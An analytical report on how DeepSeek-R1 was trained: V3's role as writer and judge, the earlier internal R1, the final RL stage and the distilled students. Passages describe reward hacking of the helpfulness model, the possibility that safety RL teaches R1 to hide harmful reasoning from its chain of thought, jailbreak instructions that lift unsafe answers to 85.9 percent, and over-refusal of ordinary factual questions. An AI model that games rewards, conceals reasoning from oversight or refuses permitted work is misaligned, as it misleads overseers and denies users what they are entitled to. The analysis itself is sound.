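DeepSeek gives numbers for the makeup of the 804,745 examples, the fine-tuning settings and the scores. It describes the readability filters in words only. It doesn't disclose the length of the first RL stage, the number of responses it sampled per problem, the rejection rates, the number of different problems or the share that V3 judged. It hasn't released Dev1, Dev2 or Dev3, and it has published only two of the reasoning examples.

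Outsiders can test V3 as a judge, since the model is *released* and its prompt is in the supplement. They could use R1-Zero to generate answers to problems that rules can grade, have V3 judge those answers, and count how often its judgments differ from the rule-based grades. This would give a rough error rate for V3, though not for the problems and answers that DeepSeek gave it.

The restart is harder to check. R1's weights descend from V3-Base whether DeepSeek trained Dev3 directly from V3-Base or continued from Dev2, so comparing the released weights of R1 and V3-Base can't show which happened. Outsiders would need Dev2's weights to show that R1 is not a continuation of Dev2.

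## DeepSeek-V3's contributions and the loop between V3 and R1

Dev2 generated the reasoning examples in the final fine-tuning set. Most of the roughly 200,000 other examples came from DeepSeek-V3 or its training data. An earlier model, also called R1, had helped produce that training data, and V3 then contributed to the later R1.

### How DeepSeek made the non-reasoning examples

DeepSeek reused parts of V3's SFT set and followed the same procedure as for V3 for the examples of writing, factual questions, translation and "self-cognition" listed in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. "Self-cognition" presumably means questions about the model itself, such as who built it. DeepSeek doesn't say what share of the examples it reused.

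R1 is supposed to reason before it answers, but an ordinary chat example has only a question and an answer. For some tasks, DeepSeek therefore prompted V3 to write a chain of thought before answering. It omitted the chain of thought for simple messages such as "hello", presumably so that R1 would learn to answer them directly. DeepSeek wanted the reasoning to be conversational, with short paragraphs and no technical formatting, and to start from the user's whole situation, including unstated needs.

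The one printed V3 example answers a request for a short poem ending in "was tentacles all along". The reasoning begins "Okay, I need to help the user" and includes a remark that the ending suggests a twist, followed by a plan for two stanzas about an underwater treasure hunt with a simple rhyme scheme. The poem follows this plan. The word "wait" never appears in the reasoning and no decision is reversed, whereas "wait" appears four times in the printed mathematics example and three times in the code example. If the poem is typical, Dev3 learned mainly planning from V3's examples and learned to check its answers from Dev2's.

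DeepSeek reports that the added reasoning helps the model notice format constraints, work out what the user wants and structure its answer, but gives no results comparing training with and without it. Dev3 scored six points higher than Dev2 on IF-Eval, but its training set had new answers as well as new reasoning, so the gain could have come from either.

According to the supplement, human annotators then "meticulously" checked the accuracy of the outputs. The first preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the same recipe without mentioning any checks. At five minutes per example, checking all 177,812 general examples once would take one person about 14,800 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work. A big team could manage that, and people had already checked some of the reused answers for V3, but the annotators may have checked only part of the set. DeepSeek doesn't say how many examples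 they rejected.

In the supplement, DeepSeek also mentions software-engineering data, such as program repair, which it left out of the first preprint. DeepSeek doesn't name the model that wrote the responses in this data, and it is unclear where they appear in its table of the 804,745 examples. They are most likely in the code row, which would explain the mismatch in DeepSeek's totals. DeepSeek also says the code data includes debugging tasks and "project-oriented coding queries". But repair tasks often come with unit tests, so Dev2 could have written some of the responses and DeepSeek could have checked them with rules. Those responses may then be among the 600,000 reasoning examples.

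### V3's own training data

V3's SFT set had 1.5 million examples, nearly twice as many as R1's. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* names two models as sources, an "internal DeepSeek-R1 model" for reasoning and DeepSeek-V2.5 for everything else. It doesn't give the number of examples from each.

The internal R1 solved mathematics problems, contest programming problems and logic puzzles. Its responses were accurate, but DeepSeek found that they suffered from overthinking, poor formatting and excessive length. DeepSeek wanted V3 to be nearly as accurate with much shorter answers, so it first trained an expert model for each field, such as mathematics or code, and then used these models to generate V3's training examples.

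If DeepSeek used the square-root problem from the printed mathematics example here, which it doesn't say it did, the expert's SFT data would contain the problem twice. One copy would have an "original response", probably a conventional worked solution. The other would have the internal R1's long response and a system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) that asks for reflection and verification. The expert would learn both styles and associate the longer one with the system prompt.

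DeepSeek then trains the expert with RL, sampling its responses at a high temperature so that they combine patterns from both kinds of data even without the system prompt. After hundreds of steps, the expert learns some of R1's habits. DeepSeek then filters the expert's responses by rejection sampling and adds the accepted ones to V3's SFT set. The report doesn't say which model the experts started from, how DeepSeek scored their responses during RL, or who wrote the original responses.

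For creative writing, role-play and simple questions, V2.5 generated the responses and human annotators checked them. DeepSeek (2024) lists the release dates as September 5 for V2.5, December 10 for an updated version, and December 26 for V3. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report doesn't specify which version of V2.5 generated the responses, but the update was released only 16 days before V3, so it probably didn't generate many of them.

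When DeepSeek reused parts of V3's SFT set for R1, it may have copied some of V2.5's answers word for word. V2.5 also wrote the programs that generate test cases for the cold-start data.

It is also unclear whether V3 wrote the added reasoning together with a new answer or wrote it to go before an answer V2.5 had already given. In the second case, what looks like planning would have been written after the answer. DeepSeek says V3 generated the reasoning "before answering the question", which suggests the first.

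V3 outperformed V2.5 despite imitating it. V3 scored 24.9 percent on SimpleQA, against 10.2 percent for the September version of V2.5, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 70.0 percent, against 50.5 percent. V3 had a much larger base model, and DeepSeek also trained it with RL after the SFT.

That RL stage used GRPO on prompts about coding, mathematics, writing, role-play and general questions. DeepSeek scored the responses with rules where possible and scored the rest with a reward model trained from V3's own SFT checkpoints. For open-ended questions, it also used V3's judgments of its own responses, combining several judgments by vote. DeepSeek describes this as constitutional AI, a method Anthropic developed in which a model judges responses against written principles. V3's judgments therefore influenced its own training before DeepSeek used the model to judge answers for R1.

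DeepSeek reports that all of V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours. R1-Zero's training run alone took 101,000, so the V3 figure can't include training an internal R1 at a similar scale. DeepSeek says its total for V3, about $5.6 million, excludes the costs of earlier research and experiments, which probably include the cost of V3's reasoning teacher.

### How much the internal R1's data helped

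DeepSeek tested this data on V2.5 rather than V3, training one version on short solutions and another on data from the expert models.

| Measure | V2.5 with short solutions | V2.5 with data from the experts |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench score (percent) | 31.1 | 37.4 |
| LiveCodeBench average response length (tokens) | 718 | 783 |
| MATH-500 score (percent) | 74.6 | 83.2 |
| MATH-500 average response length (tokens) | 769 | 1,510 |

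On MATH-500, the share of wrong answers fell by about a third, from 25.4 to 16.8 percent, but the responses became almost twice as long. The programming score rose by 6.3 points, while the responses grew by only 9 percent. Longer responses therefore can't be the main reason for the programming gain, though they may account for some of the gain in mathematics.

The baseline seems fair, since it scored close to the released September version of V2.5 on both tests. But DeepSeek didn't report a version trained directly on the internal R1's responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether using the experts was better than doing that. It also doesn't show how much V3 gained, because V3 started from a different base model and DeepSeek says it chose V3's settings to balance accuracy against length.

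Comparing V3 with the released R1 probably understates what reasoning training contributed, because V3 had already learned from an internal R1's data. V3 scored 39.2 percent on AIME 2024, while V3-Base scored 15.6 percent at the start of R1-Zero's run. Some of that increase probably came from the internal R1's data, although the two scores come from different setups and V3 had plenty of other training.

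### Two models called R1

Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *DeepSeek*, a survey of the company's models, that R1-Zero and R1 are based on V3 and were released on January 20, 2025. That order is correct for the released models, but V3's report also mentions an earlier R1. In the sketch below, arrows lead from each source to what it helped produce.

```
Before V3
  internal R1  -->  expert models  -->  V3's reasoning data
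  V2.5         -->  human checks   -->  V3's other data

By December 26, 2024
  V3-Base + both kinds of data  -->  DeepSeek-V3

By January 20, 2025
  DeepSeek-V3  -->  edits, judgments and examples  -->  released R1
```

The released R1 can't have been V3's teacher, because DeepSeek used V3 to prepare the released R1's training data. V3 and R1 seem to form a loop only because the name "R1" refers to two models, an earlier one that was V3's teacher and the released one, which came after V3.

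Some of the checking in the released R1's responses may still come from the internal R1 rather than R1-Zero. DeepSeek says it transferred R1's "verification and reflection patterns" to V3, and V3 could have passed them on when it later polished the cold-start reasoning and wrote reasoning for some of the general examples. The internal R1 is unlikely to be the main source, because R1-Zero already checked its work often without any text from V3, and Dev2 went through its own RL before generating the 600,000 reasoning examples.

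### Which model was the internal R1?

The V3 report describes the internal model only as "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models" and doesn't give its full name, size, base model or date.

One candidate for the teacher is R1-Lite-Preview, which DeepSeek released on its chat site on November 20, 2024, five weeks before V3. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model matched OpenAI's o1-preview on the AIME and MATH, and that its AIME scores rose as its reasoning got longer. It would have been a capable teacher for mathematics, and the complaint about excessive length would fit a model that does better when it writes more.

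Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* noted at the time that DeepSeek had published no model card for R1-Lite-Preview and no detailed account of its training. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, R1-Lite-Preview used a smaller base model than V2.5, which has 236 billion parameters. A later DeepLearning.AI article, *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, describes the preview as smaller than the released R1 and built on a different base model.

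If R1-Lite-Preview was the teacher, the 671-billion-parameter V3 learned to reason partly from a much smaller model. R1's training data would then also trace back to another base model and the text that model was pretrained on.

The word "internal" is slight evidence against R1-Lite-Preview being the model, since anyone could use it on the chat site. But DeepSeek may have called it internal because the weights hadn't been released, or may have used a related, unreleased model.

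R1-Zero is also possible in principle. Its training started from V3-Base alone, so DeepSeek could have trained it before the chat model, and the complaint about poor formatting fits it well. DeepSeek would then have needed to finish at least part of R1-Zero's 198-hour run before making V3's SFT data.

The timing gives no reason to assume this. In *DeepSeek Researcher Predicts Significant Progress in 2025*, Zhang (2025) reports that DeepSeek researcher Daya Guo said R1's training took only two to three weeks. V3 came out 25 days before R1, and the supplement's figures for the R1-Zero and R1 runs add up to about 12 days. DeepSeek could therefore have trained both after releasing V3, which would rule out R1-Zero as V3's teacher. These figures show only that this schedule was possible. R1-Lite-Preview or a closely related model seems the most likely teacher.

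### Errors that the writer and the judge share

V3 edited training text for R1, wrote some of that text, and judged some of Dev2's answers. It also supplied preference judgments for the final RL stage. Because V3 filled all these roles, something it gets wrong could enter the training text and then pass the check meant to catch it.

This could happen even if V3 wasn't judging its own writing. Dev2 and V3 both started from V3-Base, so they could have learned the same mistakes from the same web pages. DeepSeek trained Dev2 from Dev1, which had also learned from text that V3 had polished.

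For example, many explanations of flight falsely claim that air moves faster over the top of a wing because it has to meet the air from below at the back edge. Suppose Dev2 says that a wing produces lift by pushing air downward, then adds this false claim. If the reference answer mentions only the downward push, V3 has to judge the extra claim from its own knowledge. If V3 makes the same mistake, the answer will probably pass.

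The effect can be large even if the judge is usually reliable. Suppose 10 percent of Dev2's answers to some kind of question contain an error, and V3 accepts 5 percent of those flawed answers. Then 0.5 percent of all the answers are flawed and accepted. Now suppose that half of the errors reflect beliefs V3 shares, and that V3 accepts 60 percent of these. The overall rate at which it accepts flawed answers becomes

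0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

The share of answers that are both flawed and accepted rises to 3.25 percent, more than six times the earlier share. These numbers are invented, but the formula shows that to estimate the damage, an outsider would need to know how often V3 accepts the particular mistakes Dev2 makes, as well as V3's average error rate.

Having V3 judge each answer several times and taking the majority verdict wouldn't solve this, because voting reduces only occasional errors. If V3 accepts a wrong answer 20 percent of the time at random, a majority of five independent judgments accepts it only about 6 percent of the time. But if V3 accepts it 60 percent of the time because of a systematic error, the majority accepts it 68 percent of the time.

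DeepSeek's test of V3 as a judge shows some of the first effect. RewardBench measures how often a judge picks the better of two responses. On its reasoning questions, V3 scored 84.3 percent with single judgments and 89.2 percent when DeepSeek combined six judgments by vote, which still left about one in nine wrong. V3 probably did better on Dev2's answers, because it had a reference answer to compare them with. The supplement doesn't say whether DeepSeek used voting when V3 judged those answers.

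These results make shared errors possible, but they aren't evidence that any of those errors reached R1. RewardBench doesn't test whether V3 and Dev2 make the same mistakes. DeepSeek describes V3's judging but doesn't report auditing the accepted answers or comparing V3's verdicts with those of people or an unrelated model.

Several parts of the process limit this risk. Dev2's RL rewarded correct answers by rule, so V3's judgments had no direct influence on that stage. DeepSeek used V3 as a judge for only some of the 600,000 reasoning examples, and it describes all the mathematics questions as checkable by rules or against a reference answer. A wrong final number would usually fail either check, even if V3 would have rated the reasoning highly. The risk is greatest for longer explanations, because V3 can check the conclusion against the reference answer but not every claim leading to it.

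Human annotators are the main safeguard for the text V3 wrote. They could have corrected the claim about the wing if they knew it was false, but they were less likely to remove a bias in style, because DeepSeek asked them to verify accuracy. If V3 tends to write confident explanations or open answers in a certain way, Dev3 could learn to do the same from thousands of examples, because the style isn't a factual mistake that annotators would correct.

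### Grading V3's part in the chain

V3's weights are *released*. The general examples are *described with numbers*, and DeepSeek has printed one of them. The rules for their reasoning style and the human checks are *described in words*. Four details are *undisclosed*: the prompt that made V3 write the reasoning, the share of examples reused from V3's SFT set, the share that V2.5 wrote, and the amount of software data.

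DeepSeek has disclosed less about V3's own training. The size of its SFT set and the effect of the experts' data on V2.5 are *described with numbers*, while the training of the experts is mostly *described in words*. DeepSeek hasn't released the experts or V3's SFT set. The V3 report also doesn't identify which internal R1 model DeepSeek used, so an outsider can't tell from the report which model to use to repeat the first step, even if DeepSeek has since released its weights.

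Outsiders who test V3 as a judge of R1-Zero's answers could also measure how often it accepts mistakes it is likely to share. They would only need to add wrong answers from a model built on an unrelated base model. If V3 accepted R1-Zero's mistakes more often than equally plausible ones from the other model, the assumption of independence behind the simple error rate would be wrong. To find out how many such mistakes entered R1's training set, outsiders would need the 600,000 examples and V3's judgments of them.

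## The final reinforcement-learning stage and its reward models

Dev3 already solved mathematics and programming problems almost as well as the finished R1, but it was weaker than DeepSeek-V3 on open-ended requests. DeepSeek turned Dev3 into R1 with a final round of RL that used two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It trained the helpfulness model on V3's judgments.

### 1,700 steps, mostly on reasoning problems

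According to the revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*, this stage took 1,700 steps and kept most of the settings from the previous RL stage. DeepSeek lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher values led to incoherent text in this stage. The model trained on reasoning problems with rule-based rewards for the first 1,300 steps. DeepSeek added general prompts and the reward models only for the last 400 steps.

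The total reward is the sum of a reasoning reward, a general reward and the language reward from the earlier stage:

R = R_reasoning + R_general + R_language

R_reasoning is the rule-based score, and R_general is a reward model's score plus a format reward. Each response is scored only on the terms that apply to its prompt, so a mathematics answer gets only R_reasoning and a poem only R_general. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so it never compares a mathematics answer's reward with a poem's.

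*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* mentions 78,000 general prompts. If DeepSeek kept the batch size of 32 prompts per step, the last 400 steps covered at most 12,800 of them, about a sixth.

The table of RL data lists 66,000 general prompts and gives their output type as "Ranked Responses". A reward model trains on ranked responses, whereas R1 generates its own responses during RL. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs, so this row probably describes those pairs. If so, the number of general prompts used in the RL itself is unknown.

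### From V3's verdicts to a helpfulness score

To build the preference pairs, DeepSeek gave V3 a user's request and two responses, labeled A and B. The printed prompt instructs V3 to write its own answer first and compare both responses with it. V3 then checks whether each response is helpful, relevant and concise, and whether anything important is missing. It chooses one of five verdicts, which range from A being "significantly better" to B being "significantly better", with a tie in the middle.

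DeepSeek had V3 judge each pair of answers four times and shuffled their order at random, because a model may favor whichever answer comes first. It then averaged the four judgments and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1.

DeepSeek doesn't publish the number it assigned to each verdict, so the scores in this example are invented. Suppose a user wants to decline a wedding invitation. One response is a short, warm note, and the other offers three drafts with advice. A score of +2 means the short note is significantly better, and +1 means it is slightly better. Negative scores mean the other response is better.

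| Judgment | Label of the short note | V3's verdict | Score (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A is significantly better | +2 |
| 2 | B | B is slightly better | +1 |
| 3 | A | A is significantly better | +2 |
| 4 | B | B is slightly better | +1 |

The average is 1.5, so DeepSeek would keep the pair and mark the short note as the better response. In this example, V3 scores a response slightly higher when it is in position A, but the bias cancels out because the note appears twice in each position. Random shuffling produces this even split only 37.5 percent of the time. If the note had been B in all four judgments, the average would have been exactly 1 and DeepSeek would have dropped the pair.

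Four verdicts of "slightly better" also average exactly 1 on this invented scale, so a pair could pass only if V3 rated one response "significantly better" at least once. The reward model would then be trained only on pairs with a clear difference.

DeepSeek also made the preferred and rejected responses similar in length across the whole dataset, because the reward model might otherwise learn to favor longer answers. This overall balance doesn't rule out narrower biases, such as a preference for long advice and short poems. The first preprint reports that R1's final answers average only 689 tokens on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, which DeepSeek presents as a sign that R1 doesn't win comparisons through length.

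The reward model learns to give each response a single number. In the usual method for training on pairs, the model's scores s₁ and s₂ imply a probability that the first response is the better one:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

If the model gives the preferred note a score of 2 and the other response a score of 1, this probability is about 73 percent. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise this probability. Afterward, the model can score new responses during RL without using V3. It scores only the final answer, because DeepSeek wanted to avoid interfering with the chain of thought.

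V3 judged the responses in the 66,000 pairs, and DeepSeek doesn't name the models that wrote them. DeepSeek writes that the reward models "capture human preferences" but reports no comparison between V3's judgments and people's choices. V3 had learned partly from an earlier R1, so some of the preferences that shaped the released R1 may have come from that earlier model.

### Safety labels without published guidelines

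DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with model-generated responses to train the safety reward model. Each response was labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under guidelines that DeepSeek hasn't published. DeepSeek also doesn't say whether people or models assigned the labels. The supplement gives a different account, in which both reward models were trained on ranked responses.

The safety model scores the whole response, including the chain of thought. RL can therefore make harmful reasoning less common, but it can also teach R1 to leave such reasoning out of the text while giving the same answer. Long responses may also be a problem. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on texts of at most 8,192 tokens, and if the safety model had the same limit, it had to score chains of thought much longer than anything in its training data.

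DeepSeek publishes eleven safety standards for a separate filter on its official chat service. The filter searches users' messages for keywords and sends flagged conversations to V3, which checks R1's response against the standards. The service can then retract the response. One standard requires compliance with "local policies, laws, and regulations". The guidelines for the training labels may have been similar, but DeepSeek doesn't say so. People who download R1 get the effects of its safety training without the filter.

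Those effects look modest in DeepSeek's own tests. DeepSeek wrote 1,120 test questions in Chinese and English and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the answers. Without the filter, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2 percent of the questions and refused 5.6 percent, while V3 gave unsafe answers to 17.6 percent and refused 8.1 percent. When DeepSeek added instructions designed to get around safety training, the unsafe share rose to 85.9 percent for R1 and 36.4 percent for V3. DeepSeek doesn't give results for Dev3, so the safety reward may still have made R1 safer than Dev3.

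The safety training also made R1 refuse some ordinary factual questions that it could have answered. R1 scored 63.7 percent on the Chinese version of SimpleQA, while V3 scored 68.0 percent. In the first preprint, DeepSeek attributed the lower score to R1's tendency to refuse some questions after safety RL, and wrote that R1 could score over 70 percent without that training. DeepSeek kept the scores in the supplement but dropped this explanation.

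### What the preference scores show

The win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 62.1 percent for Dev3 to 87.6 percent for R1, and the ArenaHard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3. R1 thus overtook V3 on both tests, where Dev3 had trailed it. Mathematics scores changed by less than two points.

The last 400 steps probably account for most of the gain in preference scores. The earlier RL stage, which used only reasoning problems, had raised the AlpacaEval score by less than six points. DeepSeek publishes no scores from step 1,300, so outsiders can't separate the effect of the reward models from the effect of the reasoning problems that came before them.

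GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, judges both benchmarks by comparing R1's final answers with another model's. This is better evidence than a test judged by V3, because R1 can't have won just by exploiting biases that only V3 has. But the two judges may favor similar answers. V3-Base's pretraining text included answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have learned some of their style.

ArenaHard is also close to the training in its judging prompt, which has the same wording as the one DeepSeek gave V3 for the preference pairs. R1 therefore trained toward the benchmark's own grading criteria, although a different model applied them. The shared wording doesn't seem to explain much of the gain, because AlpacaEval uses a different prompt and R1 closed about two-thirds of the remaining gap to 100 percent on both tests.

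The scores show that GPT-4 Turbo prefers R1's answers far more often than Dev3's, but not that the answers are more accurate or how much more people would like them. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, gives some evidence of what people prefer. On January 24, 2025, four days after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. Dev3 was never in the ranking, so the votes don't measure how much the final stage helped.

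### Reward hacking

DeepSeek kept the preference phase short because it had seen reward hacking with the helpfulness model. The supplement shows a run of about 700 steps in which the reward rises while performance on Codeforces programming problems falls. The Codeforces axis runs only from 28 to 36 percent, so the drop was at most eight percentage points.

A model can learn to exploit even a small systematic error in the reward model. Suppose the reward model adds 0.2 points to any answer that ends with an offer of further help. Early in training, the 16 answers to a request differ widely in quality, so the offer hardly matters. Later, all 16 may be about equally good. If half of them include the offer, GRPO amplifies the 0.2-point difference, as it can with the language reward, and the model learns little from that request except to add the offer. This example is hypothetical, and DeepSeek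 doesn't identify the biases its model exploited.

The chart is good evidence that more training on this reward can damage programming ability. It is weaker evidence of reward hacking in DeepSeek's sense, where answers score well but people don't prefer them. The model might have improved on general requests while getting worse at programming, especially if the run included few programming problems, but DeepSeek doesn't describe the mix of prompts. People could have compared answers from early and late in the run to settle this, but DeepSeek reports no such comparison.

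Limiting the phase to 400 steps seems to have avoided a large drop in performance, since R1 scored slightly higher than Dev3 on LiveCodeBench. The last 400 steps could still have undone part of a gain from the first 1,300. DeepSeek doesn't explain why it chose 400 steps.

DeepSeek says that comparing answers with a reference is a more robust check but doesn't extend well to long or open-ended writing. For such tasks, it also relies on SFT, which is one reason R1's training set included V3's examples.

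### Grading the link from Dev3 to R1

DeepSeek has *released* the weights of R1 and of V3, which served as the preference judge, and the supplement includes the judging prompt. The length of the stage, its temperature and the sizes of the two reward-model datasets are *described with numbers*. DeepSeek hasn't released Dev3, either reward model, the preference pairs or the safety labels. The scores on which V3 based its verdicts, the safety guidelines and the mix of prompts in the last 400 steps are *undisclosed*.

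Outsiders could use V3 and the prompt to build a similar helpfulness model, but this wouldn't show them where R1's style came from. If R1 tends to open its answers in a certain way, it could have learned this from V3's training examples or from a reward model trained on V3's preference judgments.

R1's refusals are just as hard to trace. The student models were trained on the same 800,000 examples as Dev3 but had no RL stage. *R1dacted* (2025), a study of censorship in R1, tested all six students on 10,030 prompts and found R1's two common types of censorship in only a very small share of responses. This suggests that most of R1's political refusals came from the final RL stage. But the students started from Qwen and Llama weights, so they may have responded differently to the same examples.

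The examples probably contributed too. *R1dacted* prints one refusal in which a student identifies itself as DeepSeek-R1, which it is very unlikely to have learned from its original Qwen or Llama training.

Outsiders can reduce R1's refusals without knowing what caused them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes groups that fine-tuned R1 on factual answers to suppressed questions, and others that edited or removed the weights most associated with censorship. Both approaches reduced refusals while largely preserving R1's abilities. This work can show which weights the refusals depend on, but not which training examples or safety labels produced them. If Dev3's weights were available, anyone could run the same 10,030 prompts before and after the final stage and count how many refusals it added.

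## The six distilled students and later reuse of R1's outputs

DeepSeek used its final fine-tuning set twice, first to turn V3-Base into Dev3 and then to train six much smaller models. It released the six alongside R1 in January 2025 as DeepSeek-R1-Distill. These students started from models built by Alibaba and Meta, so text from DeepSeek's pipeline became training data for versions of other companies' models.

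### How DeepSeek trained the students

The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* lists the students' starting models. The 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter students began as Qwen2.5-Math models, which Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter students began as general Qwen2.5 base models, and the 8-billion-parameter student began as Meta's Llama 3.1 base model.

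Only the 70-billion-parameter student started from a model already trained to follow instructions, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, although DeepSeek lists that model under "Base Model" with the others. DeepSeek wrote in the first preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* that it chose Llama 3.3 because that model reasoned slightly better than Llama 3.1.

DeepSeek trained the students with ordinary SFT, making two to three passes through the 800,000 examples. With 64 examples per update, that comes to roughly 25,000 to 38,000 updates. The initial learning rate, which sets the size of each update, ranged from 0.0001 for the smallest student to 0.00002 for the largest.

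The students had no RL stage. DeepSeek expected RL to improve them substantially but left it to other researchers, because its main aim was to show that distillation works.

### The teacher was an earlier checkpoint

Most descriptions of the students name the finished R1 as their teacher, a claim that comes from DeepSeek. Its model card for *DeepSeek-R1* describes the training samples as "generated by DeepSeek-R1" in one place and "curated with DeepSeek-R1" in another. In the conclusion of the first preprint, DeepSeek writes that it used R1 "as the teacher model to generate 800K training samples". NVIDIA repeats the "curated" wording on its page for the 32-billion-parameter student. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey with experiments, also describes the students' training as a transfer of R1's outputs.

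DeepSeek's account of the data contradicts this. Both the first preprint and the supplement refer readers to the section on R1's own fine-tuning set for details of the 800,000 samples. DeepSeek took the reasoning examples in that set from Dev2, before R1 existed.

DeepSeek could have used the finished R1 to generate a second set of about the same size, but it describes no such set. The phrase "curated with DeepSeek-R1" is defensible if "DeepSeek-R1" includes all of the model's checkpoints. Even then, it is wrong to say that R1 generated all 800,000 samples, because about 200,000 came from DeepSeek-V3's pipeline.

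If a student is less helpful or less safe than R1, its smaller size may not be the reason, because its training text predates R1's final RL stage.

### Seven models trained on the same text

Dev3 is the fairest model to compare with the students because DeepSeek also made it by SFT alone, on the same examples. In the table, the students' scores come from the supplement and Dev3's from the revised preprint of *DeepSeek-R1*. All scores are percentages.

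| Model | Starting model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distill-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distill-Qwen-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distill-Llama-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
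| Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 78.1 | 71.2 | 64.6 |

Students trained on the same text scored from 28.9 to 78.1 percent on the AIME, so the starting model matters a great deal. Size explains much of the range, but not all. On the AIME, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen student matches a Llama student five times its size, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student beats that Llama student. The Llama student does better on GPQA's science questions, possibly because a larger model stores more facts.

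The 32-billion-parameter student, about a twentieth the size of Dev3, came within six points of it on the AIME but trailed it by nine on GPQA. Long reasoning seems to make up for small size better in competition mathematics than in science, which also requires facts that can't be worked out by reasoning.

Some of DeepSeek's claims go beyond its results. In the first preprint, DeepSeek writes that the 7-billion-parameter student outperforms OpenAI's GPT-4o "across the board", but in the table below that claim, the student scores 49.1 percent on GPQA and GPT-4o scores 49.9. In the supplement, DeepSeek finds it remarkable that a 1.5-billion-parameter student beats "the best closed-source models". It compares the student only with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, neither of which is a reasoning model, and the student beats them only in mathematics and on Codeforces. The first preprint's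 table also included o1-mini, a small closed reasoning model from OpenAI that scored 63.6 percent on the AIME, but DeepSeek left it out of the supplement's version.

DeepSeek claims that the students outperform the instruction-trained versions of the same Qwen and Llama models, and that teacher outputs work better than human-written training data. The tables of student scores also omit both comparisons, so readers can't use them to see how much each starting model gained.

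### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could do as well with R1-Zero's kind of training as with distillation. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, the starting point of one of the students, with RL on mathematics, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. As with R1-Zero, each step used 32 problems and 16 responses to each. The supplement calls the resulting model Qwen2.5-32B-Zero.

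| Test (percent) | RL on Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation into Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single responses | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| AIME 2024, most common of 64 answers | 60.0 | 83.3 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The gap is nearly 26 points on the AIME but under three on MATH-500, where both models solve almost all the problems. The AIME gap remains with voting over 64 answers per problem, where the RL model gets 18 of the 30 problems right and the student gets 25.

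This is good evidence that, for this starting model and this RL recipe, imitating text from a much larger model's pipeline worked better than learning by trial and error. DeepSeek attributes this to larger base models discovering better ways of reasoning, which smaller models can copy. The results fit that explanation, but the two runs also differ in other respects. The student trained on a different collection of problems, which also included logic and general requests. DeepSeek reports one RL run and doesn't say whether it tried other settings or whether the model was still improving when the run stopped.

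DeepSeek concludes more broadly that small models relying on this kind of RL need enormous computing power and "may not even achieve the performance of distillation". Later results make this look too pessimistic about RL. Hariri and colleagues list QwQ-32B, which Alibaba made by applying RL to a model from the same Qwen2.5-32B family. Alibaba reports results comparable to R1's. It has published little about QwQ-32B's training data, though, so it may have trained the model to imitate reasoning examples before the RL began.

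*How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites a result for a smaller model. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a corrected version of GRPO, without distillation, and it scored 43.3 percent on AIME. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5 percent. Distillation is still ahead, but by 12 points instead of 26. The comparison is rough because the test settings differ.

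DeepSeek's own experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B also shows that RL can help a small model. After RL, the model scored 18.1 percent on the 2025 AIME, while Alibaba's instruction-trained version scored 4.6 percent. The exam took place months after Alibaba had released the starting model, so memorised solutions can't explain the gain.

The reported scores also differ between documents. DeepSeek compares the model from the RL run with QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier Alibaba reasoning model, and describes the two as "on par". The first preprint and the supplement both list QwQ-32B-Preview at 50.0 percent on the AIME, three points above the RL model. The model card lists it at 44.0 percent, which would be three points below the RL model.

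DeepSeek calls distillation economical, and it does take less compute than RL when only the student's training is counted. The RL run had to generate more than five million responses, while SFT trains on existing ones. But before DeepSeek could train any of the students, it had used well over 100,000 GPU-hours on R1-Zero, Dev2 and the SFT data. Distillation takes less compute for a company that already has these models, or a research group that can download the data. The comparison doesn't show that it would for someone starting with neither.

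### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A developer can also combine the two methods. In the first preprint, DeepSeek wrote that applying RL to the students brought "significant further gains", but it gave no scores.

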